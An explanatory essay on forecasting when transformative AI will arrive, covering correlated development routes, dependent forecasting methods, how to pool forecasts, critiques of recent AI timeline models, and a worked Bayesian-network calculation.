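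The first atomic bombs used different designs. The uranium bomb used a gun design, which the scientists trusted enough to skip a full test. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

With hindsight, either material would have been enough for a first bomb in the summer of 1945. The uranium bomb was ready about two weeks after the plutonium test, so pursuing both materials brought the first working device forward very little. The parallel effort mainly guarded against failure, since nobody knew in 1942 which methods would work. It also produced bombs faster, because the next uranium bomb would have taken months. The whole effort cost about $2 billion at the time.

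Parallel work helped so much partly because the scientists had already settled the largest question the methods shared, which was whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. Enrico Fermi's team started the first one that did in December 1942, before the project had built most of its factories. The main remaining problems were specific to particular methods, such as the barrier or the stray neutrons, so one method could succeed where another failed.

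Germany also had several routes. Its scientists tried various ways of separating uranium and worked on rival reactor designs, but they had a tiny fraction of the American budget and never had enough heavy water for a working reactor. When the war ended, none of their reactors had sustained a chain reaction. The physics was the same for both countries, so Germany probably fell behind because all its routes lacked money, materials and political priority.

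### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atoms and releases energy, as the sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control it within two decades. Researchers at that time already had several designs, including:

- stellarators, which hold a hot gas called plasma in a twisted magnetic field;
- pinches, which squeeze the plasma with an electric current;
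- magnetic mirrors, which reflect it back and forth between two strong magnets.

By the end of the 1960s, fusion researchers also had the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped Soviet design, and lasers that could compress a pellet of fuel. The tokamak soon performed better than its rivals. A Western forecaster in 1955 could probably have included it only in a catch-all category for unknown routes. Even with this extra route, nobody had built a fusion power station by Bhabha's deadline.

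The fusion designs differ a lot, but they face common problems. Plasma at over 100 million degrees tends to become unstable and lose its heat, and it did so faster than early researchers expected in nearly every magnetic design. Most designs also need a wall that can withstand years of bombardment by neutrons, and a way to make tritium, a rare fuel. They also all needed funding. In 1986 the United States finished a large magnetic mirror machine and closed it without running an experiment, because the government had cut the fusion budget.

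Fusion research has made progress. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, and the fusion reaction released 3.15. But running the lasers took about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, isn't scheduled to burn its full fuel mixture until 2039. Private companies hope to be faster, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

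Someone who argued in 1955 that fusion would probably work eventually, because there were several designs, could still be right, but would have been wrong by at least half a century if they had used the same designs to support Bhabha's date.

### Twenty-seven programs

Historical cases can't show exactly how much shared difficulty matters, because developing a bomb differs from developing a vaccine in many other ways. A software experiment can hold most of those factors constant.

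John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs.

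Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 125 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence hypothesis with more than 99% confidence.

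The students had worked independently, but some had misunderstood the same awkward bit of geometry, and others had made different mistakes that happened to cause errors on the same unusual inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained how this could happen a year earlier. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. It is high for difficult inputs and low for easy ones. Two people working separately will both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the inputs gives

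P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the value we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the excess over that value. It is the variance of difficulty, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. If every input is equally difficult, the variance is zero and the failures are independent.

Suppose no program ever fails on 99 out of 100 inputs, and half of all programs fail on the other, difficult one. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is one input in 400, so adding a second program halves the failures. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on only one input in 40,000, and the second program would divide the failures by 200.

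The same formula works for routes to TAI if we replace the inputs with the different ways the world might be. In the earlier example, TAI is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard, so each route has either a 65% or a 95% chance of failing. The average is 80%, and both values are 15 points from it, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The chance that two routes both fail is therefore 0.64 + 0.0225, or about 66%, instead of 64%. This excess grows as the forecaster adds routes, and with five it reduces the chance of at least one success from 67% to 56%.

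In the software experiment, the variance described a million real inputs. The next decade will happen only once, so for TAI the variance describes how unsure a forecaster is about the difficulty. Two forecasters can therefore reasonably disagree about how dependent the same routes are on one another. A physicist at the end of 1942 knew that a chain reaction was possible and could treat the remaining problems as largely separate. A doctor in 1984 had little idea how hard HIV would be, so the failure of one vaccine should have lowered her hopes for all the others. Forecasters who think TAI could arrive anytime between the next few years and the end of the century are in a position more like the doctor's.

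Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result in 1989 to programs written by different methods. The excess in joint failures then becomes a covariance instead of a variance, so it can be zero or negative if different inputs are difficult for each method. HIV drugs and HIV vaccines faced different difficulties in this way, because the virus's ability to evade the immune system was a much bigger problem for vaccines. Scaling and a new learning method might also face different difficulties, unless the problem is a shortage of chips, which would hold back both.

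## Does agreement between forecasting methods count as separate evidence?

Forecasts of the same date can be wrong together, even if they use different methods. A forecaster can only treat the estimate from an extra method as evidence about the date, or average it with other estimates. Doing so can lower the probability of TAI by 2035, whereas an extra route to TAI never does, because it gives developers another chance to succeed.

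### One result or three?

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that TAI will arrive by 2035, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then extrapolates a trend and gets an early date. She thinks such a result had a 60% chance if TAI will arrive by then and a 20% chance if it won't. The result is three times as likely in the first case, so her odds become 3 to 9 and her probability rises to 25%.

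Two more methods then give results of the same strength. If all three methods are independent, each multiplies her odds by three, which brings the odds to 27 to 9 and her probability to 75%. If the two new methods reuse the first method's data in much the same way, their results were bound to match the first, and her probability should stay at 25%.

Good forecasting methods should agree fairly often, because their results all depend on the truth. Two methods are independent in the relevant sense if, once we knew whether TAI was near, the result of one wouldn't help us predict the result of the other. Methods that share a faulty dataset are not independent in this sense.

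Most real cases fall in between. If the second and third results are each only 1.5 times as likely when TAI is near, given the results before them, the odds become 6.75 to 9 and the probability 43%. Three independent results that are each three times as likely when TAI is far off would instead cut the forecast from 10% to 0.4%.

### How much five sources are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much a decision maker loses when sources make related errors. In the simplest case, n sources are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Together the sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

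effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five sources are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent sources. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.9, and adding more can't raise the total above 2, because the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ as the number of sources grows.

Averaging forecasts cancels only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each method's estimate of the arrival year has a typical error (standard deviation) of ten years. Averaging five independent methods reduces that to 4.5 years. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half the variance comes from a mistake that all the methods share. Averaging five of them then leaves an error of 7.7 years, and averaging a thousand still leaves 7.1.

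If the methods' errors follow bell curves, three equally strong results together shift the log-odds by the same effective number times the shift from one result. The last column below is based on three results that would each raise a forecast from 10% to 25% by itself.

| Error correlation | Five sources are worth | Most that any number can be worth | Forecast after three results |
|---|---|---|---|
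| 0 | 5 | No limit | 75% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 28% |

Experts' judgments in other fields are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the 13 forecasts about as informative as 1.6 independent ones. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since two accurate forecasters also agree. But experts mostly see the same information and often have similar training. In Broomell and Budescu's model, correlation between the pieces of information has the largest effect on how closely experts agree.

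A method that differs from the others can improve a combined forecast more than a more accurate method that resembles them. If two methods each have a typical error of ten years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a typical error of 9.5 years. Replacing one of them with a method whose typical error is 15 years, but whose errors are independent of the other's, reduces this to 9.0 years.

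Forecasts from different methods can also come from the same people. Winkler and Clemen's *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004) found that adding experts and adding methods can both improve accuracy, with diminishing returns to each. If three people each use three methods, their nine forecasts usually provide far less evidence than nine independent sources would.

### Averages and extremes

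Often a forecaster has only the finished probabilities and has to pool them. She can take an ordinary average, or she can average the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the result back to a probability. Suppose one method gives TAI by 2035 a 2% chance and another gives it 50%:

- The average of the probabilities is 26%.
- The odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

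The gap between the two averages widens as one forecast nears zero. If the 2% drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 26% to 25%, but the log-odds average falls from 12.5% to 3%. A single forecast of zero makes the log-odds average zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

An ordinary average is right when exactly one method is correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. Each method's weight is then the chance that it is correct. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when an extreme forecast probably reflects strong evidence, because it gives that forecast more influence. Log-odds averaging works badly if an extreme forecast, such as 0.1%, reflects overconfidence instead.

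Neither average can go outside the range of the forecasts, though the combined evidence sometimes supports a probability outside it. Suppose three people all start at 10%, each sees a different one of the three independent results above, and each reports 25%. Both averages give 25%, but their combined evidence supports 75%. Moving a pooled forecast further from the starting probability to account for this is called extremising.

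The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a number greater than 1, which moves the forecast further from 50%. In this example, that would move it in the wrong direction, since multiplying by three turns 25% into 3.6%. The forecast should instead move further from the 10% where the three people started, and only to the extent that they have different evidence. If all three had seen the same result, 25% would be the right answer.

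### Brains, base rates and growth

One influential forecast of the last decade was itself a weighted average. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train TAI from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest was the computation evolution needed to produce brains. Three others assumed a network about as large as a brain that learned from short, medium or long tasks, and the sixth used the size of the human genome. She gave the six anchors a total weight of 90% and the other 10% to the possibility that even the highest was too low. Kokotajlo later used her estimate to date his five programmes.

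Cotra used these anchors to estimate one quantity, the amount of computation at which some approach would work. Only one value can be correct, so weighting the anchors was appropriate, even though some of them sound like routes, since a developer could in principle rerun evolution. Every anchor also relied on the same projection of chip prices, budgets and algorithms, so if spending grew more slowly than she expected, all the dates would be too early.

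Her colleague Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI using almost no information about AI itself. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, compares the method to a puzzle about the sun. If all we knew was that it had risen on each of the past N days, how likely would it be to rise tomorrow? The classic answer, Laplace's rule, can also be applied to a run of failures:

P(success within m more years) = m / (N + m + 1)

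If researchers had tried to build AGI for 65 years without success, Laplace's rule of succession would give about a 19% chance of AGI in the next 15 years. But the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying, which is absurd. Davidson used more sceptical starting assumptions and also measured effort in researchers' time and computation. His best guess was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

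Karnofsky considered this alongside other reports. One extrapolated from the long history of economic growth and implied that explosive growth would begin between 2043 and 2065. Another found no good economic reason to rule out TAI this century, and a third found that people exaggerate how often experts have overhyped AI. In 2021, he put the probability of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

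Karnofsky used the reports to ask whether his forecast was too strange to take seriously, before turning to more detailed evidence. He didn't add their probabilities together. Davidson's 8% works well as a starting probability. The reports weren't fully separate, though, and Karnofsky disclosed that they all came from Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led. Davidson's measures of effort and Cotra's projections also both used computation.

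### Two methods with the same flaw

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, came with two methods for forecasting when a "superhuman coder", an AI that could outperform a company's best programmers, would arrive. One extended the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the gap between those tests and real work.

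The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out that both methods assumed AI would speed up its own development well before it could replace programmers, and argued that the assumed size of this speedup lacked justification. If it was too large, both dates would be too early.

Titotal also objected to a version of the time-horizon method in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, an infinite number of doublings takes only 5/0.1 = 50 months. The forecast horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at one hour or one second. A method like this gives an early date almost regardless of the data on current systems.

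The AI Futures Project, which developed both methods, later replaced them with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old methods had, in significant part because the group now expected less of a speed-up before that point. In the group's later judgement, then, an assumption shared by both methods had made both dates too early, so their agreement was weak evidence.

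### Three yardsticks and one model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried again with three anchors of its own. It was forecasting the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three anchors are ways of estimating how capable that AI must be:

- **Task length** uses time horizons measured by METR.
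- **Coding speed-up** uses estimates of how much faster AI makes engineers at AI companies.
- **Revenue** relates the leading AI company's income to its models' capabilities, and guesses what income would go with an automated coder.

The group also published a simple version of the speed-up calculation. Kokotajlo's best guess is that AI already makes these engineers twice as fast, that the excess over their normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If AI currently makes the engineers only 1.04 times as fast, roughly the lowest figure he considers plausible, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

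All three anchors produced similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident. He has a point, because engineers who exaggerate their productivity in a survey don't change a company's revenue. The task-length anchor also needed checking, because METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing one parameter, for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

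The group also does not seem to have searched for measures that happened to agree. Months earlier, in the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its members had named coding speed-up and revenue as alternatives to METR's trend.

The anchors determine only how capable the AI must be. The group uses one model to estimate when AI will be that capable, with the same projections of computing power, research staff and software progress for every anchor. If the construction of data centres slows, all three dates will be too early. The agreement is therefore decent evidence that the choice of anchor hasn't skewed the estimate, but much weaker evidence that the date is right.

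The same three people also chose the inputs for all three anchors. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Eli Lifland, one of the three, saw results from the simple calculation before setting his inputs for the speed-up anchor. Kokotajlo chose five months for the doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

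Kokotajlo also sees support in a fourth calculation. The group estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to its automated coder become 28, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, the date is early 2028. The measurements of progress are new information, but the scenario's dates originally came from Kokotajlo. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The fourth method is therefore largely his old forecast adjusted for the pace of progress since then.

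METR's simpler model raises a similar problem. Its author, Thomas Kwa, reduced the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to 8 and got a median of 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. His result is a useful check that the larger model's conclusions don't depend on its complexity, but it shouldn't count as separate evidence because his inputs were, in his words, "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around".

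These models also leave out the possibility of a slowdown that delays every date, so the agreement between the three anchors is not evidence about how likely one is. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Brendan Halstead, the group's third forecaster, gives the automated coder an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035, assuming no slowdown. If a reader sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, the 80% falls to 60%.

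### Forecasters who read the same news

Panels of people have a similar problem, because their members follow the same events. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR measurements. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which tracks several well-known forecasters, found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 had moved it earlier, while only one had done so during 2025. If ten forecasters all respond correctly to the same METR result, their agreement still reflects only one piece of evidence.

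Different groups can also make the same mistake. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) both underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests, so averaging their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

The institute's survey in April and May 2026 suggests this may be continuing. It asked for the longest time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year, counting only tasks the AI completes 80% of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven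 months of the year left.

### How far apart forecasters are

Current median forecasts span more than twenty years. According to a reader's comment on the August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts is less than two and a half years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast for AGI is 2050.

Several others fall in between. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an older set of predictions, lists the February forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of thousands of users. Sentinel, a forecasting team that monitors global risks, has published a range for superintelligence. Toby Ord gives his own forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, along with one by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

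| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | By about early 2029 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Metaculus | A general AI system | 2033 | None stated |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | None stated |
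| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039 | No slowdown or catastrophe |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, as judged by the institute's panel | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different endpoints. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at almost all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A laboratory system that was too expensive to sell could count as TAI without meeting this definition.

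The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after AGI first exists. Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misreport. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error involving such a question, and the institute revised the report.

The 2050 median also leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039. Without the condition, the median would be in the late 2050s rather than 2050. (These are rough figures, since medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly.)

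In the same survey, experts also answered a question closer to TAI, about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance to a "technology of the millennium", comparable with agriculture, and 11% to something larger, comparable with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the 20% for AGI by about the same date. Many of these experts apparently think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, so their 2050 forecast for AGI is a poor guide to when they expect TAI.

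Even so, different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. Sentinel's endpoint requires more skill than the institute's, yet Sentinel's median is 11 years earlier. Excluding slowdowns and catastrophes accounts for part of that difference, but the two groups also seem to disagree about how fast AI will progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and work closely together, but their forecasts haven't converged either, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning".

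### The case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks that most people shouldn't try to settle this disagreement and should instead spread their probability over a wide range of dates. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone else to be confident of a narrow range. Many of those people also have broad distributions themselves, including some who are famous for predicting a single year.

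Kokotajlo is Ord's main example. In the distribution Ord describes, which predates the August forecast, the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years, and he puts the chance of TAI within five years at about one in five.

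Ord thinks much of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. He also warns governments not to treat the uncertainty as permission to plan for whichever date they prefer.

Combining forecasters who disagree produces a wide distribution even if each is confident. Suppose one forecaster's bell curve is centred on 2030 and another's on 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. An equal-weight mixture of the two has a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11 years. Agreement between methods that share assumptions is a poor reason to narrow the distribution again, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they have in common.

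A broad distribution can still give some forecasters more weight than others. Ord's first argument assumes that the people who disagree are about equally reliable, and their track records offer some evidence on whether they are. Experts and superforecasters expected slower progress on AI tests than happened, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has happened so far. Neither record shows who is right about TAI, because improving on tests is very different from transforming society. But the errors ran in opposite directions, so averaging forecasts from both groups should cancel more error than adding another forecaster from either one.

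For a forecast about 2035, the pooling rule matters less than whose forecasts are included. Kokotajlo's older distribution, as described by Ord, implies roughly a 73% chance of AI matching top experts by the end of 2035. Suppose a more sceptical forecaster gives the same event 15%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 44%, and averaging their log-odds gives 41%. Adding a second sceptic at 15% lowers the average probability to 34%, even though the second sceptic may have read only what the first had.

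## How can a forecaster weigh correlated routes?

A pooled forecast doesn't show how much each route contributes to it. A forecaster who wants to know what her own beliefs about the routes imply can work through seven steps:

1. Fix the endpoint and the date.
2. Merge routes that differ only in name.
3. List the conditions that several routes share.
4. Estimate each route's chance of success under every combination of those conditions.
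5. Calculate the chance that at least one route succeeds under each combination, then take the weighted average.
6. Add a catch-all for routes that aren't on the list.
7. Vary the inputs and see how far the answer moves.

The result is a small Bayesian network, a model of uncertain events that specifies which events affect which others. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), simpler risk models often treat events as independent, while a Bayesian network makes their dependence explicit.

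### Choosing the routes and conditions

The deadline can affect a forecast more than anything else in it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also applied their ten steps to the year 2100 and got about 41%, a hundred times their figure for 2043. A war or depression could delay development for decades and still leave time to finish before 2100. Here the endpoint is TAI in a laboratory, and the deadline is the end of 2035.

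To decide whether two routes should count as one, a forecaster can try to describe a future in which one succeeds and the other fails. Such a future is hard to describe for reinforcement learning and larger training runs, so they count together here as scaling. Automated research needs the same chips as scaling, but it counts as a second route because it could fail for a different reason, such as poor judgement about which experiments to run. The table of conditions accounts for the shared need for chips. A new learning method is the third route.

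The seven scenarios in *Pathways to short TAI timelines* reduce to the same three routes. The paper classes economic feedback as a form of recursive improvement, but here it is part of a condition the routes share, because it works largely by paying for chips and research.

This example uses two conditions:

- **Inputs and permission continue.** Developers can go on expanding their supply of chips, electricity and money, and nobody stops them from training.
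- **The remaining problem is tractable.** What AI systems still lack would take no more than about ten years of research at the present pace.

A forecaster needs to define tractability without mentioning whether anyone succeeds, because if "tractable" meant that somebody builds TAI by 2035, she would be assuming her answer. A suitable definition can be very precise. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, Henrion (2013) describes a network he built with a plant pathologist to diagnose root disease in apple trees. They defined permanent damage as a 60% loss of fruit this year and 15% in every later year.

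Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations a forecaster has to consider. With three routes, two conditions require 14 estimates and five require 101, and few people could give that many thoughtful answers.

### A worked forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that inputs and permission continue with probability 75%, the problem is tractable with probability 50%, and the two are independent. The forecaster then estimates how well each route would do in each of the four possible worlds.

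| Inputs and permission continue? | Problem tractable? | Probability | Scaling | Automated research | New method | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 37.5% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 89% |
| Yes | No | 37.5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| No | Yes | 12.5% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| No | No | 12.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The last column uses the formula for independent routes within each row. In the top row all three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 11.2%, so at least one succeeds with probability 88.8%. Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives

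0.375 × 0.888 + 0.375 × 0.2305 + 0.125 × 0.352 + 0.125 × 0.059 ≈ 47%

The same weighting gives marginal probabilities of 26% for scaling, 29% for automated research and 17% for a new method. Combining these as if the routes were independent would give 56%, which is 9 points too high.

The argument from several routes partly holds, since the combined probability of 47% is well above the 29% for the best single route. The other two routes add 18 points, but they would have added 27 if the routes were independent. About 70% of the total comes from the top row, in which both conditions hold.

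Engineers use the same structure for machines. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) includes a model of a satellite antenna with two parts that can fail from a common cause. The parts fail with probabilities of 1.9% and 1.3% when the cause is absent, and 18.7% and 14.3% when it is present. The cause has a 10.8% probability of being present. If nothing else connects the parts, the probability that both fail is 0.31%, about three times the product of their overall failure rates.

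The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent within each row. The forecaster can test this by imagining that both conditions hold and scaling fails anyway. If that would lower her 60% estimate for automated research, she has left out a condition. The missing condition might be that skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work, which would help both routes.

Henrion found a missing condition this way in a network that linked weather records both to cold damage in an orchard and to reports of cold damage in the surrounding region. The pathologist realised that the orchard damage and the reports were still connected even when he knew the weather. Actual damage across the region connected them, so he and Henrion added it to the network.

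If the catch-all for unlisted routes has a 3% chance of success in every row, it adds 3% of the 53% of futures in which the named routes all fail. That is 1.6 percentage points, which brings the total to 49%. Brain emulation belongs in the catch-all because it is too unlikely by 2035 to justify its own column.

A forecaster can easily count the catch-all twice, because her figure for a named route may already include the chance that something unlisted would succeed. Henrion corrects for this by dividing the named route's chance of failure by the catch-all's chance of failure. With the catch-all at 3%, a new method with a 30% chance in the top row has a corrected chance of failure of 0.7/0.97, so its own chance of success is about 28%.

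The pathologist's answers provide a small check on the corrected formula. He gave late growth in the trees a 10% chance when none of the listed causes was present, 60% after a warm autumn and 80% after late pruning. The formula implies 91% after both, and he had independently said 90%. The calculations below leave out the catch-all to make the effects of the named routes easier to see.

### Which numbers matter most

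The next step is to change the inputs and recalculate.

| Change | Chance of TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Remove the new method | 41% |
| Double the new method's chance in every row | 53% |
| Lower tractability to 30% | 36% |
| Raise tractability to 70% | 58% |
| Lower the chance that inputs and permission continue to 55% | 40% |
| Raise that chance to 95% | 54% |

In this example, the shared condition, tractability, affects the forecast more than the third route does. Raising the probability of tractability from 30% to 70% changes the forecast by 22 percentage points, while adding a new method as the third route changes it by 6. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study how hard the remaining problem is before looking for a fourth route.

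Henrion's "sensitivity range" lets a forecaster find the effect of a condition without recalculating every case. It is the difference between the forecast when the condition certainly holds and the forecast when it certainly doesn't. For tractability, the two forecasts are 75.4% and 18.8%, a difference of 56.6 points, so raising the probability of tractability by ten points raises the TAI forecast by 5.7 points. For inputs and permission, the same increase raises the forecast by 3.5 points.

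The individual estimates in the table matter less. Raising scaling's chance in the top row from 60% to 70% adds only about one percentage point to the total, because that row has a probability of 37.5% and another route often succeeds in that row anyway. So rough figures are good enough for most of the table. Henrion's pathologist began with phrases such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up" and then chose from a short list of round numbers.

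Errors in the same direction change the total more. If the forecaster was in an optimistic mood and all twelve estimates should be a third lower, the total falls from 47% to 36%. She should also avoid zeros, using a small chance such as 1% instead, because no amount of encouraging news would raise a route's chance in a row from zero.

Treating the two conditions as independent makes little difference here. They might tend to occur together, because investors are more likely to keep paying when progress comes easily. But one might also make the other less likely, if rapid progress frightens governments into restricting training, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. If inputs and permission continue with probability 85% when the problem is tractable and 65% when it isn't, the total probability is 49%. Swapping the two figures gives 45%.

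### After scaling stalls

Suppose the forecaster learns that scaling won't produce TAI by 2035, but not why. She multiplies each row's probability by the chance that scaling would fail in that row, then divides the results by their sum so they add up to 100% again.

| Conditions that hold | Probability before | Chance that scaling fails | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 37.5% | 40% | 20% |
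| Only inputs and permission | 37.5% | 95% | 48% |
| Only tractability | 12.5% | 90% | 15% |
| Neither | 12.5% | 99% | 17% |

The news that scaling has not worked makes the favourable world less likely, because scaling would probably have worked there. The chance of tractability falls from 50% to 35%, and the chance that inputs and permission continue falls from 75% to 68%. These two changes lower the chance that automated research works from 29% to 20%, and the chance that a new method works from 17% to 13%.

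The overall forecast drops from 47% to 29%, the chance that at least one of the two remaining routes succeeds. If the routes had been independent, that chance would still have been 41%.

Learning the cause of the stall would change the estimate again. The chance of TAI by 2035 is 16% if inputs or permission failed, but 35% if both held up and scaling failed anyway. A forecaster therefore learns much more from a report that explains a stall than from a headline that only announces it.

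The more confident a forecaster is in scaling, the more its failure can lower the chances she gives the other routes. Suppose the forecaster had given scaling a 90% chance in the top row instead of 60%. Her original forecast would have been slightly higher, at 50%. But scaling's failure would have been stronger evidence that one of the conditions didn't hold, and would have lowered her forecast to 21%.

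Real news is usually less conclusive. Suppose a large training run disappoints, and this is three times as likely if scaling will fail as if it will succeed. Scaling's chance of success then drops from 26% to about 10%, and the overall forecast drops from 47% to 36%. This assumes that the result affects the other routes' chances only through what it shows about scaling's prospects.

A ratio like "three times" has to be estimated carefully, especially when news contradicts a confident belief. Henrion's pathologist was 95% sure from the weather that a region had cold damage, but nobody had reported any. He put the chance of no reports at 2.5% if there was damage and 95% if there wasn't, which lowered the probability of damage to 33%. If he had said 10% instead of 2.5%, the probability would have been 67%.

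The 29% also assumes that the news arrives now. After a stall in 2030, the forecaster would need to re-estimate the table for the remaining five years.

### Shortcuts

If a forecaster guesses an arrival year for each route and uses the earliest, the result will be too early on average, even if the guesses are unbiased, because the earliest guess tends to be one that errs early. Suppose three routes would all arrive in 2040, and each guess has an independent error with a standard deviation of five years. The earliest guess will then be about four years too early on average.

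Another method is to replace the table of conditions with a single number for dependence. Engineers who assess reactors and other hazardous plants often use the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. It is the default in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed spare equipment, and higher values for parts that share their design, surroundings or maintenance.

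A forecaster can adapt this by supposing that a single event might make all the routes fail. If that event accounts for 10% of a typical route's chance of failing, the three routes together have a 55% chance of success, almost the same as if they were independent. To reproduce the 47%, the event would have to account for about half of a typical route's chance of failing. Routes to TAI that share chips, investors and an unsolved problem are much less separate than a plant's backup pumps, so a forecaster can't use the plant's figure.

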